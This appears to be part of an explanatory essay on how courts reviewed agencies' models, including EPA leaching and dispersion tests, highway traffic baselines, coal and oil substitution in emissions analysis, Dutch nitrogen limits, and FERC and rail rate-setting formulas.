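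The manufacturers lost on another objection, that MDI leaks from many points around a factory while the model treats it as coming out of one stack. EPA admitted that treating leaks as a stack generally makes the predicted concentration too high. It kept the simplification because most factories release most of these pollutants from a single point, and the manufacturers had produced no specific evidence that MDI was different. The court accepted this reasoning because an agency does not have to justify a general model again for every chemical.

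The court cancelled the listing of MDI partly for a reason unconnected with the dispersion model. EPA had said it would list only pollutants with serious health effects, but it based its safe level for MDI on a study of nasal damage in rats.

### A landfill test applied to the wrong landfill

Water seeping through buried waste can dissolve poisons and carry them into wells. EPA's leaching test simulates this in a laboratory by mixing ground-up waste with a fluid, filtering the mixture and measuring the poisons in the liquid. The test represents a municipal landfill containing 5 per cent industrial waste and 95 per cent household rubbish, which EPA chose as a plausible worst case. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit accepted this scenario in general, but found that EPA had not shown how it related to waste from mining and mineral processing (Environmental Law Reporter's *Edison Elec. Inst. v. EPA*).

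*Columbia Falls* was about the carbon linings of the pots used to smelt aluminium. Smelters replace these every four to seven years, and the used linings contain cyanide, arsenic and fluoride. In 1996 EPA banned companies from burying them untreated, and used the leaching test to decide whether treatment had made the arsenic and fluoride safe enough. Almost all the treatment took place at one plant in Arkansas, where Reynolds Metals crushed the linings, added limestone and sand, and heated the mixture in a kiln.

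The treated waste passed the test, but in September 1996 EPA obtained measurements of the liquid draining from Reynolds's landfill. It contained 6.55 milligrams of arsenic per litre, against a limit of 5.0, and 2,228 milligrams of fluoride, against a limit of 48. Arsenic and fluoride dissolve best in alkaline conditions, and the landfill held only treated linings, which are highly alkaline. In a municipal landfill, other rubbish would have diluted the alkali.

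EPA admitted that the test was "not a good model" for this waste but kept using it, arguing that Reynolds's process still did some good because it destroyed most of the cyanide. Randolph replied that this did not justify using a test EPA knew was inaccurate. The court cancelled the treatment standard. It also cancelled the ban on burying untreated linings, because a ban without a workable standard might have forced smelters to close. The court let EPA ask for time to write a temporary standard.

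EPA's lawyers argued that the court should ignore the new measurements because they came after the 1996 rule. The court considered them because EPA had reopened the question in 1997, when it postponed the ban, and an agency that reconsiders a rule has to address what it has learned since.

Two years later, the D.C. Circuit reviewed the leaching test again. EPA now had evidence that mineral processing waste ended up in municipal landfills. It listed 14 cases, calling two likely and the others only possible or potential. In one of the likely cases, a witness had seen a truckload from a smelter go into a municipal landfill. EPA also showed that many processing plants were near towns and produced little enough waste for a town's landfill to take. Randolph and Ginsburg (2000), in *Association of Battery Recyclers, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, disagreed about how much this evidence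 proved.

Ginsburg, for the majority, upheld the test for mineral processing waste in general. The industry objected that few of the landfills matched EPA's mixture of 95 per cent rubbish and 5 per cent industrial waste, but he thought it was merely restating that a model is a simplification. He rejected the test for one type of waste, the residue from old plants that made gas for towns. Those plants had closed about 40 years earlier, so the waste could reach a landfill only if someone dug it up during a clean-up. EPA relied on a power industry handbook that mentioned municipal landfills as an option for non-hazardous waste. Ginsburg did not find "a shred of evidence" that anyone had taken clean-up waste to one, or was likely to.

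Randolph dissented on the gas plants. The majority had accepted 14 examples as enough for almost all of the 358 types of waste the rule covered, and EPA had 14 examples for gas-plant waste alone. Ginsburg answered that nobody had challenged the other types individually, and that the gas-plant examples did not show what happens to waste from a clean-up. Ginsburg's distinction is logical, but Randolph had a point about consistency, because an agency may need more evidence for one challenged use than for hundreds of unchallenged ones.

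### Trucks counted where their owners registered them

A model can also go out of date before the agency acts on it. In 2004 California's San Joaquin Valley adopted a plan to reduce ozone, which forms partly from the nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust. The plan used the state model EMFAC2002 to estimate vehicle emissions. According to Earthjustice's *Court Rejects Weak Central Valley Air Pollution Plan*, the model placed trucks' emissions where the trucks were registered rather than where they drove. A newer version, EMFAC2007, gave much higher figures for nitrogen oxides. EPA approved the plan in 2010 using the old figures.

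The Sierra Club and other groups sued in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. They argued that EPA had approved the plan knowing that its data were outdated and inaccurate (Gould, 2012). EPA argued that the data needed to be current only when the state submitted the plan, and its internal guidance and past practice supported this position (Midpage, *Sierra Club v. United States*, 2012). It also argued that states could never finish a plan if they had to revise their figures whenever new data appeared (Greenberg Glusker, *Ninth Circuit Invalidates EPA's Approval of Valley's 2004 One-Hour Ozone SIP*).

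EPA lost the case. It had spent six years on the plan and, as Courthouse News reported, did not try to explain the gap between the old and new estimates. EPA's worry is reasonable when a revision arrives a few weeks before a decision and changes little, but it is much weaker when the agency has had the better figures for about three years and they make the problem look substantially worse.

### What separated winners from losers

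The same model often won and lost, depending on what EPA used it for.

| Model | Use that the court accepted | Use that the court rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MAXT-24 | Hills, after EPA adjusted it in response to monitor readings | Gusty weather, against the advice of EPA's own conference |
| Generic dispersion model | Leaks treated as a stack, with no specific evidence about MDI | A solid treated as a gas |
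| Leaching test | Mineral processing waste, with 14 cases of possible disposal | Aluminium pot linings, after real leachate contradicted it |

EPA could win with modest evidence. The Dayton monitors and the 14 landfill cases proved very little, but they gave the court some reason to think that the model described the real world. EPA usually lost when it had specific contrary evidence and answered with an assertion or not at all. Critics therefore have to provide some of that evidence. The manufacturers documented MDI's physical properties and won on that point, but they did not document the leaks and lost on that one.

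Gas-plant waste and the Lake Erie plants are harder cases, because nobody had shown that the model gave a wrong answer in either. EPA lost because it had no evidence about a feature that plainly set each case apart, which was the 40-year gap for the gas-plant waste and the lake for the Lake Erie plants. In that situation, validation is close to a legal requirement, even though no general rule demands it. Testing CRSTER on the lakeshore would have taken at least a year, so an agency that waits for a lawsuit before it tests a model may have no usable limit while the test runs.

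## Comparing action with inaction in road and fuel models

Some decisions depend on the difference between two runs of a model. To estimate a new road's effects, an agency forecasts the region's future once with the road and once without it, and attributes the difference to the road. The forecast without the road is called the baseline. If the baseline is wrong, the agency will misjudge the road's effects even when the model suits the region well.

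Most American lawsuits about baselines rely on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Before a federal agency carries out or pays for a project that will significantly affect the environment, it must publish an environmental impact statement. The statement compares the project with alternatives, which must include doing nothing. The agency may still choose a harmful option, because the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", as the Supreme Court put it in 1989.

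### How a travel-demand model works

Highway planners forecast traffic with a travel-demand model, which typically works in four steps:

1. Planners divide the region into zones and forecast how many households and jobs each zone will have in, say, 2035.
2. The model converts households and jobs into trips, because homes, workplaces and shops each generate a certain number a day.
3. It matches starting points with destinations, sending more trips to places that are nearby or have many jobs.
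4. It puts each trip on the quickest route and counts the cars on every road. Busy roads slow down, so it repeats this step until the routes settle.

Errors in the baseline usually occur in the first step. A new road shortens journeys, so more people who work in the city want to live along it, and builders put houses there. Suppose a region would have 110,000 households in 2035 with the road and 100,000 without it, and each household makes eight car trips a day.

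| | Without the road | With the road | Effect of the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts | 100,000 households, 800,000 trips | 110,000 households, 880,000 trips | 10,000 households, 80,000 trips |
| One forecast for both | 110,000 households, 880,000 trips | 110,000 households, 880,000 trips | None |

If planners use 110,000 households in both the run with the road and the run without it, the difference between the runs won't include the 10,000 extra households, their traffic, or the woodland cleared for their homes. The same mistake makes the road look more necessary, because the run without it puts 80,000 too many trips on the old roads.

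### A toll road in its own baseline

North Carolina's transport department and the Federal Highway Administration made a version of this mistake with the Monroe Connector, a 20-mile toll road near Charlotte that would cost about $800 million. They took their growth figures from the regional planning organisation, which forecast population and jobs for each county and then divided the growth among 571 zones. A zone's share depended on factors such as building land, sewers and the travel time to work. The planners calculated travel times from the roads they expected the region to have, including the Monroe Connector. The two agencies then used these figures as their forecast of growth without the road.

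The agencies forecast more traffic in 2035 without the road than with it, which led conservation groups to ask whether the baseline already included the road. The agencies replaced the figures with lower ones, saying only that they had "inadvertently overestimated" them. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, which had to consider the road's effect on endangered species, asked the same question, and a consultant told it that the planners' projections did not account for the road. When the Service asked whether the agencies were "doubly sure", the consultant asked local officials if they agreed with its assumption. They generally did, and the Service dropped its opposition. The agencies again denied that the projections included the road when they approved it in August 2010, and admitted that they did only after the groups sued.

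In *North Carolina Wildlife Federation v. North Carolina Department of Transportation*, Motz (2012), writing for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina, held that the agencies had broken the Act by concealing the assumption and giving false answers about it. Under the *Chenery* rule, their admission in court came too late to help them. The agencies also argued that the error affected only one of several factors. Motz answered that travel time to work had disproportionate weight in the model, and that the agencies had repeatedly noted that shorter journeys encourage development.

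The court left open whether the agencies could use the planners' figures at all. In *Laguna Greenbelt*, a 1994 case about a toll road in California, the Ninth Circuit had accepted planning documents that assumed the road existed, but 98.5 per cent of the land that road would serve was already built on or committed to uses that did not depend on it. With so little land left to develop, the forecasts with and without the road would have been nearly the same, and the North Carolina agencies had no such evidence for their own road.

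The agencies withdrew their approval in July 2012 and ran the forecast again without the toll road. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Clean Air Carolina v. North Carolina Department of Transportation* (2016), the new projections of travel times and land use were identical to the old ones. The agencies approved the road again in May 2014, and the groups sued again. AASHTO's *Clean Air Carolina v. NCDOT*, a summary by the association of state highway officials, reports that the trial judge had some doubts about the age of the traffic data but accepted the forecasts because the agencies had repeatedly tested them against newer figures. He also accepted their conclusion that the region would grow by the same amount with or without the road. The Fourth Circuit upheld his decision in June 2016.

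An identical result is a little suspicious. The toll road might not change where people live, or the method might have been too coarse to detect a change. But the agencies had now disclosed the assumption and answered the groups' expert, so the groups could no longer win by showing that the agencies had misled the public.

The groups had also relied on a 2015 ruling against another toll road near Charlotte, the Gaston East-West Connector. In that case, the agencies' county totals already assumed the road would be built, and the model run without the road only moved the same growth to different zones. The trial judge in the Monroe case thought this difference between the cases was critical. The Fourth Circuit set the Gaston judgment aside in *Catawba Riverkeeper Foundation* (Diaz, 2016).

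### Highway 23 and the 10 per cent rule

Wisconsin wanted federal money to widen 19 miles of Highway 23 from two lanes to four. An inflated growth forecast would distort this decision too, by making cheaper alternatives, such as adding passing lanes, look inadequate. Traffic on the highway had peaked in about 2005 and then declined, yet the state forecast growth until 2035. A land-use group, 1000 Friends of Wisconsin, asked how the state had reached its forecast.

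The state used a travel-demand model and checked it with a simpler program that extended the trend in past traffic counts. If the model's forecast was more than 10 per cent above the trend, the state's written method called for a compromise. *1000 Friends of Wisconsin, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation*, a 2015 trial court decision from the Eastern District of Wisconsin, gives an example in which the trend forecast is 7,800 cars a day and the model forecast is 9,500. The state should then use 8,580, which is 10 per cent above the trend.

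Judge Lynn Adelman found that the agencies had described both tools but never published the results of either, so nobody could tell how they had made their forecasts. New official projections showed the area's population growing about a third as fast as before, and the agencies had also not considered what that meant for traffic. He cancelled the federal approval.

The state then published the missing results, which showed that it had not followed its own rule. It had used the model's forecast throughout, although on four of the seven segments that forecast was between 11.8 and 18.2 per cent above the trend. The state explained that both forecasts were within 10 per cent of their average. Adelman (2016), in *1000 Friends of Wisconsin Inc v. United States Department of Transportation*, rejected this as an after-the-fact justification. Comparing the forecasts with their average is also a much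 weaker check. In the example above, both forecasts are within 10 per cent of their average of 8,650, even though the model's is almost 22 per cent above the trend.

Wisconsin appealed, but the US Department of Transportation did not. In 2017 the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal by two votes to one (Associated Press, 2017), without ruling on the forecasts. AASHTO's *1000 Friends of Wisconsin v. USDOT* explains that Adelman's order bound only the federal department, so the appeals court could not restore the funding even if it agreed with the state. Wisconsin remained free to widen the road with its own money.

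Adelman did defer to the agencies on two points. He let them use the travel-demand model, despite complaints that it was inaccurate on rural roads, because the group had not suggested a better one. He also accepted forecasts that left out induced travel, the new and longer trips people make once a road is less congested. The impact statement acknowledged that the wider road would bring more driving and emissions, and the group had not identified an established way to calculate how much. Like the error in the household example, leaving out induced travel ignores some of the traffic that the project creates.

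### A rail forecast without Metrorail

Opponents of Maryland's Purple Line, a 16-mile light railway through the suburbs of Washington, also challenged its passenger forecast, arguing that it was out of date. About a quarter of the expected passengers would change to or from Metrorail, the city's rapid-transit system, which had been losing passengers since 2009 and had safety problems. A trial judge cancelled the federal approval and told the Federal Transit Administration to look at the problem.

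Maryland examined five possible futures for Metrorail up to 2040:

- Ridership recovers and returns to its earlier rate of growth.
- It grows more slowly.
- It stays flat.
- It keeps falling at the rate of the past decade.
- Metrorail closes.

The federal agency concluded that in all five possible futures, light rail would serve the project's purposes at least as well as any alternative. The trial judge was not satisfied, because the agency had not said which future was most likely.

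In *Friends of the Capital Crescent Trail v. Federal Transit Administration*, the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling (Rogers, 2017). The agency could leave the question open because its choice did not depend on the answer. Even if Metrorail closed, light rail would be faster than buses and carry more people between the suburbs, and no alternative would have a Metrorail connection. Fewer passengers would not increase the environmental damage, since the line would take up the same land. The opponents' experts had criticised the agency's assumptions about Purple Line ridership without offering figures of their own.

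Wisconsin had made no comparable argument. Adelman noted that the state never claimed it would have rejected the passing lanes even with lower traffic forecasts. Maryland's scenarios were persuasive because they tested the decision and not just the forecast. They did not show that the Purple Line would still be worth its cost with fewer passengers, and Maryland had already acknowledged that rapid buses would be more cost-effective, but the Act does not require a project to be worth its cost.

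### Coal that other mines would supply

An agency that approves a mine also has to estimate what would happen without it. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases federal land, proposed four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The leases would let two existing mines keep producing about 230 million tons a year, almost a fifth of the country's coal. Burning that coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to roughly 6 per cent of US emissions in 2008. But BLM concluded in 2010 that the leases would make no difference to national emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal if it didn't issue them.

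Briscoe (2017) wrote the opinion in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* for the Tenth Circuit, which covers Wyoming. She found nothing in the record to support this assumption of "perfect substitution". BLM itself had said that the replacement coal would cost more. At a higher price, some power companies would switch to other fuels. In the high-cost scenario of a federal energy forecast that BLM relied on, coal was 52 per cent more expensive in 2030 than in the main forecast, and Americans used 16 per cent less of it.

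BLM answered that population and demand for electricity would grow anyway, but growth that happens with or without the leases does not affect the difference between issuing them and not issuing them. At this scale, even a small shortfall in replacement coal matters. If other mines replaced 90 per cent of the coal and carbon-free power replaced the rest, the leases would add about 38 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

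Wyoming's lawyers made a better argument, that the replacement coal would come from the same region at the same low cost. The court rejected it because BLM had never made that argument itself and had suggested that the coal would come from elsewhere.

The environmental groups pointed out that BLM could have used the government's own model of energy markets. Briscoe held that BLM did not have to use a model but could not base its choice on an assumption that contradicted basic economics. The court ordered BLM to revise its analysis and left the leases in force. Mining had already begun under three of them.

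### Oil left out of the market model

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which oversees offshore drilling, did use a market model, but the model left out foreign consumers. An oil company wanted to extract about 120 million barrels from the Liberty field off northern Alaska. BOEM estimated the emissions from producing and burning that oil and compared them with the emissions from the energy that would replace it if the oil were not extracted.

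| | Emissions (million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent) |
|---|---|
| Drilling at Liberty | 64.57 |
| Not drilling | 89.94 |

According to these figures, leaving the oil in the ground would increase emissions by 25.37 million metric tons. BOEM explained that the replacement oil would come from countries with weaker environmental standards and would have to travel further.

Paez (2020), in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt*, first rejected a complaint that BOEM had calculated the two figures by different methods. BOEM had added the replacement energy to the emissions from not drilling, but subtracting it from the emissions from drilling would have produced the same difference between the two figures.

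But the Ninth Circuit agreed with the environmental groups that the comparison left out an important effect on foreign oil consumption. Oil from Liberty would add to the world's supply and lower the price, so people abroad would buy more. BOEM's model assumed that foreign consumption would be the same with or without the project. It therefore counted the foreign oil that Americans would import without the project, but not the drop in consumption abroad.

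Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.43 metric tons of carbon dioxide. Drilling would therefore have to raise foreign consumption by about 59 million barrels, half the oil in the field, to cancel the advantage BOEM had found. Paez did not hold that drilling would raise consumption that much. The opinion cites a BOEM estimate that consumption would fall by between one and six billion barrels without drilling. That estimate can hardly refer to Liberty alone, which holds far less oil.

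BOEM said that the effect would be negligible and that it lacked reliable information about foreign consumption, but it cited no evidence for either claim. The groups had submitted studies with such estimates, including one that used BOEM's own published figures. BOEM objected that these studies rested on simplistic assumptions. Paez replied that BOEM's own model assumed nearly constant demand for oil and gas over 40 to 70 years and an unlimited supply of foreign oil. BOEM had to estimate the effect or explain properly why it could not. The court cancelled the approval because of this failure and faults in the government's study of the effects on polar bears.

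In 2021, a federal trial judge cancelled another Alaskan oil project, Willow, partly because of the same omission. BLM added foreign consumption to its analysis and approved a smaller version in 2023. The Ninth Circuit ruled on that approval in *Sovereign Iñupiat for a Living Arctic v. Bureau of Land Management* (2025), two weeks after the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County* to defer more to agencies on impact statements. The Ninth Circuit found one fault, unrelated to the market model. BLM had ruled out some alternatives because they would not fully develop the oil field, but had not explained whether the version it chose met that standard. The court left the approval in force.

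### How far from a motorway to calculate nitrogen

A forecast of a project's effects also needs a geographic limit. For ViA15, a plan to extend the A15 motorway to join the A12, the Dutch government had to calculate how much nitrogen the traffic would deposit on protected natural areas. It used AERIUS, the software from the earlier dispute over farm permits. At first the minister counted deposits only within 5 kilometres of the road. In January 2021 the Council of State found that she had not adequately justified this limit.

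The government then adopted a limit of 25 kilometres, first for the motorway and from January 2022 for every project that emits nitrogen. Around a single source such as a farm, this limit covers 25 times the area that a 5-kilometre limit would. For roads, AERIUS uses one model for the first 5 kilometres and another from there to 25. Opponents argued that the first model underestimated deposits and that the minister should use the second over the full 25 kilometres.

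On 5 April 2023, the Council of State accepted both the models and the new limit (Pitane Blue, 2023). The minister relied on studies by RIVM, the institute that manages AERIUS, and TNO, a research organisation. These studies persuaded the court that nobody could reliably attribute nitrogen to a particular project beyond 25 kilometres. BOEM had also said it lacked reliable information, but without research to support that claim.

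The court treated nitrogen that lands further away as part of the national total, which the government must control by other means. Opponents cannot challenge those means in a case about a single road or farm, so many small deposits could add up to a serious one without counting against any of the projects that caused them.

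## Models that set prices and payments

Maryland could defend its light rail line without saying how many people would ride it, because light rail did at least as well as the alternatives in every forecast. But a regulator that uses a model to set a price must settle on one figure. If the model gives a return of 9.98 per cent, the company is allowed to earn that much, and a change to the model that alters the return also alters customers' bills.

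Price cases also involve few parties, most of which have money. A lower price for customers means less revenue for the company, and a lower levy for one EU bank means higher levies for the others, so each side hires economists to examine the formulas. Utility Dive reports that American electricity companies can recover their lawyers' fees from customers. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School complains that customers therefore pay for lawsuits that could raise their own bills.

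Judges give regulators a wide choice of method in these cases. They object mainly when a regulator changes its method without a good reason, or treats similar companies differently.

### Telephone lines at today's cost

A monopoly's accounts are a poor guide to a fair price because they include the cost of its old equipment and its mistakes. Some regulators therefore estimate what an efficient company would spend to provide the same service.

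The FCC did this after Congress told the established telephone companies in 1996 to lease parts of their networks to new competitors at cost-based prices. The agency assumed a network that used the most efficient equipment currently available but kept the existing sites where customers' lines meet. Suppose a company paid $5 million for equipment that serves 10,000 lines for ten years, and equivalent equipment now costs $2 million. Ignoring interest and upkeep, the price based on past spending is $50 a line each year, and the price based on an efficient replacement is $20.

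The companies argued that "cost" could only mean what they had spent on the equipment they were leasing. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court found nothing in the statute that tied the price to past investment. It upheld the method because the companies had not shown it was unreasonable. The Court relied partly on a doctrine of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which it abandoned in 2024. A court would now decide for itself what "cost" means, but would still review the calculation deferentially.

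The method has a drawback for investors, because a company that buys equipment this year knows that cheaper equipment may soon reduce the price it can charge. The regulator can compensate by assuming that equipment loses value faster or by allowing a higher profit, but each adds another disputed assumption to the model.

### An imaginary railway

The Surface Transportation Board, the federal rail regulator, uses an imaginary company to judge freight rates. The Board protects "captive" shippers, such as a power station that only one railroad can supply with coal. It can review a rate only if the railroad's revenue from the traffic is at least 180 per cent of the variable costs of carrying it, which rise with the amount of traffic. A computer program estimates those costs from the railroad's network-wide averages, as the D.C. Circuit explained in 2008.

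Most shippers then choose the stand-alone cost test. The shipper designs an imaginary new railroad, fully efficient, that would carry its own freight and that of other customers on the same lines. The real railroad's rate is unreasonable to the extent that it exceeds the cost of running the imaginary one, including a reasonable profit. This protects the shipper from paying for the railroad's inefficiency or for lines it doesn't use. But according to the D.C. Circuit's *CSX Transportation, Inc., et al. v. Surface Transportation Board* (2009), one such case can cost a shipper $5 million, so hardly anyone except coal companies used the test.

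The regulator spent years looking for something cheaper. The railroads' trade association offered a computer model but refused to provide the source code, so the regulator ran sample cases through it. The model would have allowed a rate of 5,000 per cent of variable costs, fifty times what it cost the railroad to carry the extra freight, and the regulator rejected the model. Running sample cases is a useful way to examine a secret model, but it is better at exposing a bad model than at confirming a good one, because a model can pass every sample and still fail on the next case.

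In 2007 the Board let shippers choose between the full test and two simpler ones. The middle option uses part of the real railroad instead of an imaginary one, and caps the shipper's recovery at $5 million over five years. The simplest compares the rate with three benchmarks and caps recovery at $1 million. Shippers thought these limits were too low. Judge David Tatel worked through a $7.5 million claim. The full test would leave the shipper $2.5 million after legal costs. The middle option would leave $4 million, because the shipper would give up $2.5 million of its claim at the start and then spend about $1 million on the case. The court accepted the limits anyway. It held that the Board could decide how to balance accuracy against access to a cheap procedure, and did not have to quantify that balance.

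The railroads objected that some of the data used in the simplest test was stale. One benchmark in that test comes from similar shipments in a national sample of freight records, and the Board let the parties choose shipments from the four most recent years. If freight rates have been rising, a comparison with shipments from four years ago makes today's rate look too high.

The D.C. Circuit rejected all these challenges in June 2009, but changed its mind about the freight records after a rehearing later that year. The Board had proposed using one year of records and then adopted four without asking for comments on the change, so the court cancelled that part of the rule, as it had the truck drivers' 11-hour limit.

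### Dividing the revenue from a shared journey

An imaginary railway usually carries some freight for only part of its journey, and the real railroad carries it the rest of the way. The Board has to decide how to divide the customer's payment for that freight between the two. The more it assigns to the imaginary railway, the less that railway needs to charge the complaining shipper, and the more unreasonable the real rate looks.

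The Board originally divided the payment in proportion to the average total cost of each part. A busy line has a low average cost because many trains share the cost of the track. But if the payment was small, this method could give one part less than its variable cost. The Board therefore changed the method to give each part its variable cost first and then divide what was left in proportion to total cost.

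For example, a customer might pay $120 for a shipment that the imaginary railway carries over a busy main line and the real railroad carries over a quiet branch.

| | Main line | Branch line |
|---|---|---|
| Variable cost | $30 | $30 |
| Share of fixed cost | $10 | $50 |
| Total cost | $40 | $80 |
| Revenue under the original method | $40 | $80 |
| Revenue under the modified method | $50 | $70 |

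Under the modified method, the Board first gives each line $30 to cover its variable cost. It then splits the remaining $60 in proportion to total cost, giving $20 to the main line and $40 to the branch. The main line gains $10 because its variable cost counts twice, once when the Board covers it directly and again as part of total cost. If the Board had split the remaining $60 in proportion to fixed cost alone, the main line would again have received $40 in total and the branch $80.

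The railroad BNSF made this objection after the Board changed the method during a case brought by Western Fuels, which buys coal for power cooperatives. The Board let Western Fuels redesign its imaginary railway to suit the new method and then ordered $345 million in relief. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Board's expertise on the redesign, but sent the case back because the Board had not answered the claim that its new method was biased.

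The Board replied to only part of BNSF's argument and said the rest was outside the court's instructions. In 2014 the court ruled that the Board should also have answered BNSF's objection about proportionality, according to Justia's *BNSF Railway Co. v. STB, et al* (2014). BNSF first went to court in 2009, and five years later no judge had decided whether the modified method was sound. In July 2013 the Board had adopted another way to divide revenue, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that change because the Board had explained it adequately.

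### Electricity returns in New England

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must ensure that the prices for using long-distance power lines are "just and reasonable". Part of the price is the return on equity, the yearly profit that the lines' owners may earn on the money their shareholders invested. This return must be high enough to attract investors but no higher than customers should have to pay.

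Since the 1980s FERC has estimated this return with a discounted-cash-flow model. The model rests on the assumption that a share is worth all its future dividends, with less weight on later ones. In simplified form, the return that investors expect is

r = D / P + g

where D is next year's dividend, P is the share price and g is the expected growth rate. If a $50 share pays $2.50 and investors expect growth of 4 per cent, they expect a return of 9 per cent. Companies that own power lines often have no share price of their own, so FERC applies the formula to a group of similar companies that do. The results form a range that FERC calls the "zone of reasonableness", and it usually picks the midpoint.

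In 2011 customers in New England complained that the local owners' return of 11.14 per cent, set in 2006, was too high. FERC calculated a new range of 7.03 to 11.74 per cent, with a midpoint of 9.39. It considered the midpoint too low because financial markets had been abnormal since the recession and the model might not be reliable. It looked at other evidence and in 2014 chose 10.57 per cent, the midpoint of the upper half of the range.

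Both sides sued and won in the D.C. Circuit's *Emera Maine, et al. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2017). The owners won because FERC may replace an existing price only after finding it unlawful. FERC had reasoned that the existing 11.14 percent return must be unlawful because its model now gave a lower number. But FERC's range contained many returns that might be reasonable, so choosing one did not make all the others unlawful. The court also rejected the owners' argument that FERC had to accept any return within the range.

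The customers won because FERC had not explained why it chose 10.57 per cent. That figure was higher than 35 of the 38 results from FERC's own model, and higher than 89 per cent of the returns that state regulators had allowed. FERC had used the upper midpoint before, but for companies riskier than their comparison group, whereas it had found these owners similar in risk to theirs.

Three other models had produced results of 10.4 per cent, 10.7 to 10.8 per cent, and 12.1 per cent. The midpoint of the first two results is almost exactly 10.57 per cent, so FERC might have been able to use them to justify choosing that figure. But it insisted that it had used the other models only to show that 9.39 per cent was too low. Under the *Chenery* rule, the court could not supply that justification itself.

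### A model that FERC rejected and restored

FERC had used the same method for MISO, which runs the grid in 15 states from Louisiana to Minnesota. In 2016 it cut the owners' return there from 12.38 to 10.32 per cent. After *Emera Maine* it reopened the case and redesigned its method, with these results:

| Decision | Models | Return |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Discounted cash flow, capital-asset | 9.88% |
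| May 2020 | Discounted cash flow, capital-asset, risk-premium | 10.02% |
| October 2024 | Discounted cash flow, capital-asset | 9.98% |

The capital-asset model starts with the interest on government bonds and adds a reward for risk:

return = bond rate + beta × (market return − bond rate)

Beta measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market. If government bonds pay 3 per cent, the market returns 10 per cent and a company's beta is 0.95, its return is 9.65 per cent.

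The risk-premium model takes the average gap between the returns FERC allowed in the past and the interest on utility companies' bonds at the time, and adds it to the current interest rate on those bonds. If FERC had always allowed 10 per cent when bonds paid 6, the gap would be 4 points, and the model would give 9 per cent when bonds pay 5. FERC then raised the gap by 0.77 points for each point that interest rates fell, so a one-point fall lowered the return by only 0.23 points.

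In 2019 FERC rejected this model and gave several pages of reasons. Six months later FERC brought it back, saying the model's defects did not outweigh the benefits of using a variety of models. The D.C. Circuit compared the two decisions in *MISO Transmission Owners, et al. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2022).

| FERC's objection in 2019 | FERC's position in 2020 |
|---|---|
| The return hardly responds to financial markets, which "defies general financial logic". | It did not explain how its changes solved this. |
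| Nothing much shows that investors use the model. | Investors want more from shares than from bonds, and they watch the returns FERC allows. |
| FERC's past decisions determine its new ones. | All the models are partly circular, and averaging them reduces the problem. |
| It resembles the capital-asset model, so one type of reasoning would count twice. | The two models use different inputs. |

An agency may change its mind, but it must give a reasoned explanation for disregarding the facts behind its earlier choice. Judge Justin Walker wrote that an agency "ignoring its own qualms is not reasoned decisionmaking", and the court cancelled FERC's orders.

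Invented numbers can illustrate the last objection in the table. Suppose the cash-flow model gives 9.0 per cent and the capital-asset model 10.4, an average of 9.7. Adding a risk-premium model that gives 10.7 raises the average to 10.03. On $1 billion of equity, that increase is worth about $3.3 million a year. But if the capital-asset and risk-premium models are two versions of one idea, FERC could average them first, to get 10.55, and then average that with 9.0. The result is about 9.78, so the third model adds only about $750,000 a year. In this example, FERC's choice to count the models equally matters more than its choice to include the third one.

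FERC's change of mind was harder to defend because in 2019 it had listed many defects in the model, and the court could hold it to that list. Saying less about rejected models would also be risky for an agency, because a court can overturn a decision that doesn't explain why the agency rejected a model it had originally proposed to use.

The court upheld FERC's other changes to the method. For example, FERC raised the weight on short-term growth forecasts in its cash-flow model from two-thirds to four-fifths, with long-term forecasts making up the rest. FERC explained that long-term forecasts serve to correct distortions in the short-term ones and that the two had recently moved closer together, and the court found this explanation sufficient.

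It also let FERC combine data that did not quite match. FERC had measured companies' betas against the New York Stock Exchange but calculated the market return from the S&P 500, a narrower group of large companies. Nobody had supplied betas for the right period based on the S&P 500, so FERC had done the best it could. In a later case, FERC had such betas and used them.

### Twelve years of refunds

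FERC's final return on equity for MISO, 9.98 per cent, is only 0.04 percentage points below the one the court cancelled, a difference of $400,000 a year on $1 billion of equity. The reduction from the original 12.38 per cent is worth $24 million a year on the same investment.

Customers won't get all of that back. The law normally allows refunds for only 15 months after a complaint, but the D.C. Circuit held in *MISO Transmission Owners, et al. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2026) that FERC may order refunds for longer to correct its own mistakes after losing in court. The owners therefore owe refunds for the first 15 months and for the period from September 2016, when FERC first set a new return, to October 2024. A second group of customers had complained in February 2015 to cover the gap between those periods. FERC dismissed that complaint because by then it had to judge the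 new return, which was reasonable. Customers therefore get no refund for the more than 19 months in between, when they paid the old return.

Louisiana's utility regulator offered FERC new data that would have removed the mismatch between the New York Stock Exchange and the S&P 500, but only when it asked FERC to reconsider the 2024 decision. The court held that FERC could refuse to consider data submitted that late.

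New England customers waited even longer: FERC replaced the return that the court had cancelled in *Emera Maine* in March 2026, more than 14 years after their complaint. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC issues long awaited New England ROE order and backdates lower returns* (2026) explains that FERC used the cash-flow and capital-asset models and left out the risk-premium model, as it had for MISO. For companies of average risk, the two models together gave a range of 8.72 to 10.41 per cent. The old return of 11.14 per cent was above that range, so FERC presumed that it was unlawful and set the new return at the midpoint, 9.57 per cent. This met both of the court's objections from 2017. The decision rested on financial data from October 2012 to March 2013, thirteen years earlier.

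The new return will save customers about $140 million a year, and refunds could exceed $1.5 billion, according to the Maine Office of the Public Advocate, which represents the state's utility customers. The owners have appealed. Maine's share was still on hold in October, according to *$130M refund to Maine customers in limbo as electric utilities appeal order* (Erdenesanaa, 2026).

Frequent changes of method also hurt the companies that build power lines, because their investments take decades to earn back. After the 2022 ruling, Utility Dive recalled that FERC commissioner Richard Glick had urged his colleagues to stop the "endless fiddling" with the formula. The courts allow such changes, but FERC must explain each one, which makes them slower and more expensive.

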